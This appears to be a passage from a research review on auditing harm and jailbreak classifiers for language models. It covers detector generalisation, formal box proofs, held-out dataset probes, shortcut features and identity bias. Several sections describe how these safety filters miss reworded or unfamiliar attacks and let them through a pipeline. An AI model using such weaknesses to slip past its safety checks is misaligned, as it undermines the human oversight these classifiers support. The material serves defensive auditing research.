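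Majhi and colleagues tested jailbreak detectors on prompts from the same sources as the detectors' training data and, in a separate experiment, on attacks from five sources that were not in that data.

| Model | Size | F1, familiar sources | Attacks caught, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | about 15,000 features | 0.964 | 27% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 184 million parameters | 0.963 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion parameters | 0.974 | 67% |

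The word-count model performs nearly as well as the others until attackers change their wording. It gives almost no weight to words missing from its training data, so it tends to classify unfamiliar attacks as harmless. The same weakness would probably affect dialect and slang, but Majhi and colleagues tested only English and didn't score dialects separately.

Specialist subjects have received less attention. *Semalith v1.4* reports that no other public guard model has labels for financial services, although regulators in several countries have rules about what a firm may tell its clients. Those rules may determine whether a sentence about an investment is acceptable, and a network can't apply rules that its training didn't cover.

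### Narrow and open properties

How large a checker needs to be depends heavily on the property it checks. A short program can exactly check narrow properties, such as balanced brackets, a valid date format or the presence of an item from a fixed list.

Personal data is a less exact but still fairly narrow property. Majhi and colleagues found that a model using only 100 word features detects it with an F1 of 0.988, though flagging every example would score 0.936 because 88% of the test examples contained personal data. For toxicity, a similar model stayed near 0.51 even with 20,000 features. Only 8% of those examples were toxic, so flagging everything would score 0.15. Majhi and colleagues attribute the low toxicity score to the subjective nature of the task, the quality of the labels and the rarity of toxic examples.

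Larger models are better even at the narrow task of finding texts with personal data. A counting model missed 2.1% of these texts, and the 2-billion-parameter model missed 0.5%. A developer might still prefer the counting model because an auditor can read all its weights. But a miss rate of 2% is high if a system can learn which texts the checker misses.

Harm and deception are open properties, because new ways of causing harm or misleading people keep appearing, and the evidence may lie outside the text. "The brakes have passed inspection" is deceptive if the speaker knows they failed, but no network of any size can detect that from the sentence alone. The benchmarks contain similar problems. One example labelled unsafe consists only of the words "Yes, that is the one", taken from a longer conversation. GLiGuard classified it as safe, which was reasonable without the rest of the conversation.

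### Splitting harm into smaller checks

If no small network can judge harm as a whole, a developer might divide the judgement into narrower questions. Girón and colleagues did this for hate speech. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it targets a protected group, whether it calls for violence, and whether the speaker endorses the message or is only quoting it. A decision tree turns the ten answers into a verdict.

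An auditor can understand this tree completely. It has at most 100 leaves, because each leaf must hold at least 1% of the training examples. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations, so a computer can list the verdict for every one. The auditor could then check, for instance, that changing the answer about violence from no to yes never turns a rejection into an acceptance.

A language model still has to make the harder judgments that the tree relies on, such as whether a speaker is quoting a slur or using it, and small models do this badly. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the checklist scored 0.743 on HateCheck, barely above the 0.718 from simply asking the model whether the text was hateful. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the checklist raised the score from 0.783 to 0.898. Errors can also add up across questions. If each answer were right 95% of the time and the errors were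 independent, all ten would be right for only 60% of texts.

The models in this experiment answered from instructions and a few examples. A developer could instead train a separate small network for each question, which might work better. Training helped on the undivided task, where the 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.883. A network that recognises slurs might be small enough to audit, but one that recognises quotation or satire would still have to interpret the surrounding text.

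GLiGuard uses a simpler rule to combine its judgements. It gives a general verdict on safety and also looks for 14 categories of harm and 11 types of attack, and its makers tested letting any one of these cause a rejection. Adding the harm categories raised F1 from 93.4 to 97.7 on a benchmark of clearly dangerous prompts, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on a benchmark with many borderline cases. Adding the attack types as well lowered F1 on the borderline benchmark to 66.9.

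Under this rule, adding a check can never let a harmful output through, but every check adds false alarms. If each of the 26 checks independently rejected 1% of good outputs, together they would reject 23%. But GLiGuard's checks are not independent, since they all rely on the same backbone and may fail on the same texts.

How a developer combines a small check with a large network also matters. In a pipeline built by Majhi and colleagues, a counting model classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a larger network. The counting model confidently accepted 72% of attacks from new sources, so those attacks never reached the larger network.

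A safer arrangement would let the small check reject outputs but never approve them without the larger network's agreement. Suppose an auditor proves that a small check rejects every output that contains a name from a list of dangerous chemicals. That guarantee holds for the whole system, even if the larger network judges badly. But it covers only the names and spellings on the list, so the system would still depend on the larger network to catch a recipe that describes a chemical without naming it.

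## What audits of harm classifiers have found

An auditor can prove that a check rejects every name on a list of chemicals because the list defines what the check must reject. Toxic text has no such definition, so in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues used examples instead. They ran 10,000 toxic samples through three classifiers, marked out the regions where the internal representations of these samples lay, and tried to prove that each classifier flags everything in those regions. None of the proofs succeeded. Other researchers have found several harm classifiers that depend on phrasing, on single words or on signs of which dataset a text came from.

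### Drawing a box around toxic text

The team built its classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each one, the head has one weight for each number x₁, x₂ and so on in the backbone's list:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold. The proof takes four steps:

1. Run the toxic samples through the backbone and record the numbers for each.
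2. For every position i in the list, find the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value uᵢ among the samples. Together these limits form a box with as many dimensions as the list has numbers.
3. Calculate the lowest z anywhere in the box: z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.
4. If the score at z_min is above the threshold, the head flags every point in the box.

The formula is exact because each term of the sum can take its minimum independently. A term with a positive weight is smallest when its input is at the lower limit, and a term with a negative weight is smallest when its input is at the upper limit. The score rises with z, so the lowest z gives the lowest score. The calculation takes one pass through the weights and needs no solver.

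Take a head with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, a threshold of 0.5, and toxic samples at (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1). Their z values are 0.5 and 1.5, which give scores of 0.62 and 0.82, so the head flags both. The box around them runs from 0.5 to 1.5 in the first dimension and from 0 to 1 in the second, and

z_min = min(1, 3) + min(0, −1) − 0.5 = −0.5.

This is a score of about 0.38. It belongs to the corner (0.5, 1), where there is no sample, and it breaks the guarantee.

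Kezins and colleagues reduce the empty space by rotating the box to follow the directions in which the samples vary. In the example, the rotated box is the line segment between the two samples. The lowest score on that segment is 0.62, so the proof now succeeds, although the classifier has not changed. For any head of this kind, the z of a weighted average of samples is the same weighted average of their z values. A head that flags every sample therefore also flags every point between them, and the proof for a box around those samples can fail only because of points that are not weighted averages of them.

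### Every box failed

The team tried a single box for each classifier, then sorted the samples into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. Both versions failed for all three classifiers.

A second method replaces the boxes with bell curves fitted to the samples. It gives the probability, which the team calls coverage, that a point drawn from the curves scores above the threshold. The table shows coverage for a threshold that balances the two kinds of error and for a more cautious one, low enough to catch all 100 toxic samples in a separate test. The number of harmless test samples flagged, out of 100, is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

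| Classifier | Coverage, balanced | Harmless flagged | Coverage, cautious | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25 | 98% | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3 | 80% | 3 |
| BERT | 55% | 6 | 100% | 59 |

BERT reaches full coverage only at a threshold that flags more than half of the harmless samples. At the balanced threshold it caught 86 of the 100 toxic test samples, a much higher rate than its coverage of 55%. Either the 10,000 samples are harder than the test samples, or the single bell curve used to calculate BERT's coverage fits the 10,000 badly. Counting how many of the 10,000 samples BERT flags would settle this without relying on a curve.

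### How much the failures prove

A failing corner may not correspond to any text. The team could not turn a point in the box back into words, so it could not show a sentence that the classifier misses. It therefore looked at the samples themselves, and some scored as low as 0.070 on BERT, 0.002 on GPT-2 and 0.003 on Llama, well below every threshold. The single box contains all the samples, so one such sample is enough to make it fail, regardless of the corners.

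The classifiers therefore do miss toxic samples, but running them on those samples is enough to reveal this. Llama had caught all 100 toxic samples in the smaller run. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 100 samples is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%, or 300 in 10,000, so the larger run was likely to reveal misses that the smaller one had not. The evidence is weaker still for the clustered boxes. The team reports one result for each set of boxes, so some boxes in a failing set may have passed.

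It is also unclear whether a good classifier should satisfy the guarantee. When the team drew GPT-2's box from 9,900 samples and tested it on new ones, the box contained 83% of the toxic samples but also roughly half of the harmless ones. A classifier that satisfied the guarantee would have to flag those harmless samples too.

Llama's box had the opposite problem, since it held only 23% of the new toxic samples. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to Llama spreading its representations of harm over a vast area, but the number of dimensions could explain most of it. If a new sample resembles the other 9,900, it has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside their range in a given dimension. Over Llama's 4,096 dimensions, these chances can add up to 83%, which would leave as little as 17% of new samples inside the box. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the same calculation leaves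 at least 84% inside, close to the 83% the team measured for that model.

Even a successful proof would have covered only the head, and only the kinds of harm in the samples. The samples came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hateful statements, and the team notes that the regions include nothing about weapons, privacy or self-harm. The labels are also questionable. One of the two examples of a missed sample is a string of insults about women followed by a reply about local news articles. A classifier that judges replies could reasonably pass it.

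### Holding out whole datasets

A proof about a region does not show an auditor which properties of a text change the score. Fomin (2026) investigated this in *When Benchmarks Lie* for linear probes that detect malicious prompts, which include harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions planted in emails or documents. The study, from the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets containing a total of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

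The usual way to test such a probe is to mix all the prompts, train on four fifths and test on the rest. The training data then contains prompts closely related to every test prompt. Fomin instead held out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the held-out dataset.

| Language model | AUC, mixed prompts | AUC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
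| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outranks a malicious one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Results also differ widely between datasets, which can't be seen from the averages. With the threshold at 0.5, the Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in one unfamiliar dataset and 43% in another, although both consist mainly of direct requests for harmful content.

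Most of the datasets contain prompts of only one class. The Enron emails, for instance, are all harmless, so a probe that detects the layout of an Enron email can classify every one of them correctly without detecting malice. The datasets are easy to tell apart, since a separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source among the 18 datasets 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

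To see whether the probes use these signs, Fomin turned to sparse autoencoders, which break the activity of a single layer into features much as a crosscoder does for many layers, with only a few features active at a time. A probe trained on these features has one weight per feature. If a feature reflects malice, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing from training. Fomin's measure, called retention, is the worst case:

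retention = the smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets), over every i.

One feature that seemed to separate the classes well had a retention of 3%, because its weight fell almost to zero when one dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below one half on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, and other cut-offs give Llama figures from 14% to 56%.

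When Fomin removed all 14 of these features, the average AUC on the unfamiliar datasets with both classes barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently carry the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the poor results on unfamiliar data, although they look like the cause. In another test, removing the 16 directions of activity that best identify the dataset reduced accuracy by 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Signs of the dataset and signs of malice seem to overlap, so a developer cannot simply remove the first without losing some of the second. None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar data.

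### Reading one verdict

Fomin also examined one verdict, on a disguised request about explosives that the classifier flagged with a score of 0.896. A feature's contribution is its weight times its activity. The two largest contributions came from features interpreted as "toxic roleplay" (15.9) and "harmful AI responses" (13.4), and one about chemicals and explosives added 3.2. These fit the text, but the third-largest contribution (10.8) came from a feature for non-English or encoded text, even though the request was in plain English. Features for garbled characters, multilingual text and inappropriate content about minors were also in the top ten.

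The top ten contributions add up to about 60. A score of 0.896 corresponds to a total of about 2.2, so everything outside the top ten must subtract nearly 58. An auditor who read only the top ten features would have a plausible explanation of the verdict but would miss opposing contributions of almost the same size. Fomin describes such explanations as indicative rather than exhaustive. The feature names are also uncertain, because they summarise the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

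### Phrasing and vocabulary

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on familiar data. They then had a language model make harmful requests harmless while keeping the grammar the same, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests. When the team rephrased these harmless requests so that they no longer sounded like the originals, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with violent vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

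On unfamiliar datasets, the same kind of probe missed most harmful requests, and in one case it missed all of them. This is a much steeper drop than Fomin found. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, whereas Fomin trained on more than a dozen. They also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so part of the drop could come from a threshold that no longer suits the data, which would not affect AUC. In both studies, a near-perfect score on familiar data was weak evidence that a probe detects harm.

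A higher score on unfamiliar data is not conclusive evidence that a probe detects harmfulness. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after each prompt asking the language model to classify it, then used a probe to read the model's activity at that point. On Llama, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the probe's average AUC on unfamiliar datasets by 3.8 points. Asking for "A" or "B", without defining the letters, raised it by 3.6. The named categories had a clear advantage over the letters only when false alarms had to be very rare. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe detects real harmfulness.

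### Filters built from named concepts

If a probe's features have recognisable meanings, a developer might write the filter as a rule about them. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, did this with a language model of 1 billion parameters. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on harmful prompts, but only 473 features were active to any significant degree. They classified 339 of these as junk because they responded to filler words or punctuation, and kept the 134 that responded to meaningful content such as crime and policing.

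Their best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of the 134 features are strongly active on the same word or word fragment. It caught 78.8% of 250 harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 21.6% of 250 safe ones. An ordinary guard model of similar size caught 39.2% but blocked no safe prompts. The team appears to have chosen each rule's settings using its results on these same prompts, so the best rule's figures are probably optimistic.

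The rule fits in one sentence, but its verdicts are still hard to understand. About 2 trillion different sets of eight features would satisfy it, and each of the 134 features responds to several categories of harm, which for 131 of them include "illegal and dangerous activities". An auditor who learns that eight such features were active knows little more than that the filter classified the prompt as suspicious.

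*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes an even simpler classifier for toxic text, which uses features that are active more often on toxic examples than on clean ones. Each positive verdict can be traced to a feature, a layer and a position in the text. The method does not require anyone to interpret the features first, so an auditor can trace a verdict to a feature without knowing what the feature means. The guardrail in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) instead marks the words that are supposed to justify its verdict. These marks come from a separate output trained alongside the verdict. To confirm that the marked words affect the verdict, an auditor would have to remove them and see whether it changes.

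### Names of identity groups

The best-known fault in toxicity classifiers is treating the names of groups of people as signs of toxicity. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, cites *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), in which Dixon, Li and colleagues documented the fault. If most training comments that mention gay people are insults, a classifier can learn to treat the word "gay" as evidence of toxicity and penalise people who merely describe themselves. Relying on the word this way usually gives the right answer on test comments from the same source.

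*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such habits. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a short piece of code that can check any text. The program keeps the patterns that occur unusually often with one label. It then edits each pattern out of real examples, trying to preserve their meaning, and measures how much the classifier's score changes. This last step is needed because the classifier may not use every pattern in the data. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns and RoBERTa, a similar network, on only six. When several patterns occur in one text, the program removes them together by default, so a change in the score can't always be attributed to one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava also retrained the last layer of a toxicity classifier on examples balanced by the confirmed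 patterns. When comments were grouped by correct label and identity mentioned, accuracy on the worst group matched the 70.1% of an earlier method that needs people to label the identities.

Current guard models show similar differences. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of web sentences that mention transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people. Two other guard models showed gaps of 15 and 25 percentage points. All of these sentences had already triggered at least one simpler filter, and the two groups of sentences may differ in other ways, such as how many are sexually explicit. The gaps are a reason to suspect that the group names themselves change the verdict, but only an editing test like the one in *UNMASK* would show that they do.

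### Whether a known rule is the right one

Fully understanding how a harm classifier works would not settle what it should flag. An audit could show that a classifier flags a text exactly when it contains a word from a list of slurs. People would still disagree about whether it should, because some want every slur removed and others want exceptions for quotation, history or members of the group who use the word about themselves.

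Stranisci and colleagues provide some measure of it. Two annotators read 500 sentences, chosen to include many on which automated systems disagreed, and decided whether to remove each one. They gave the same answer for 85%. Because both preferred to keep most sentences, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. The guard models also disagreed with one another, and Llama Guard, whose categories come from its developer's usage policy, stood furthest apart. Two students cannot represent the public, and deciding what to remove from training data differs from judging whether a text is unsafe. Still, a classifier that copied one of these annotators perfectly would be wrong about 75 of the 500 sentences in the eyes of the other. A training label usually records one answer and discards the rest. (One of the guard models, Qwen3Guard,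 has a third label, "controversial", which preserves some of the disagreement.)

One reply is that people can at least dispute a rule they can read. Someone who knows that a filter flags every slur can argue for an exception. Without the rule, they would see only a few odd verdicts and couldn't tell whether those were accidents. People can also reject a rule without agreeing on what harm is. Hardly anyone would defend a filter that raises its score because a text names a minority or resembles an Enron email. But this reply depends on the rule's terms meaning what they appear to mean, and the broad features in *LLMSymGuard* show that such terms can easily mislead.

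Auditors found some of these faults by testing the classifiers. Fomin found the drop in performance by holding out datasets, and Wang and colleagues found the reliance on phrasing by rewriting sentences. Auditors also learned things from reading features that scores could not have shown. Fomin's features showed that a classifier had judged an English text correctly partly because of signs of a foreign language. Aswal and Hudelot found a feature that responded to the word "here" in an opening phrase they had placed before every prompt. Scores on those prompts could not reveal whether the filter depended on the phrase, but an auditor who has seen the feature knows to test the filter without it.
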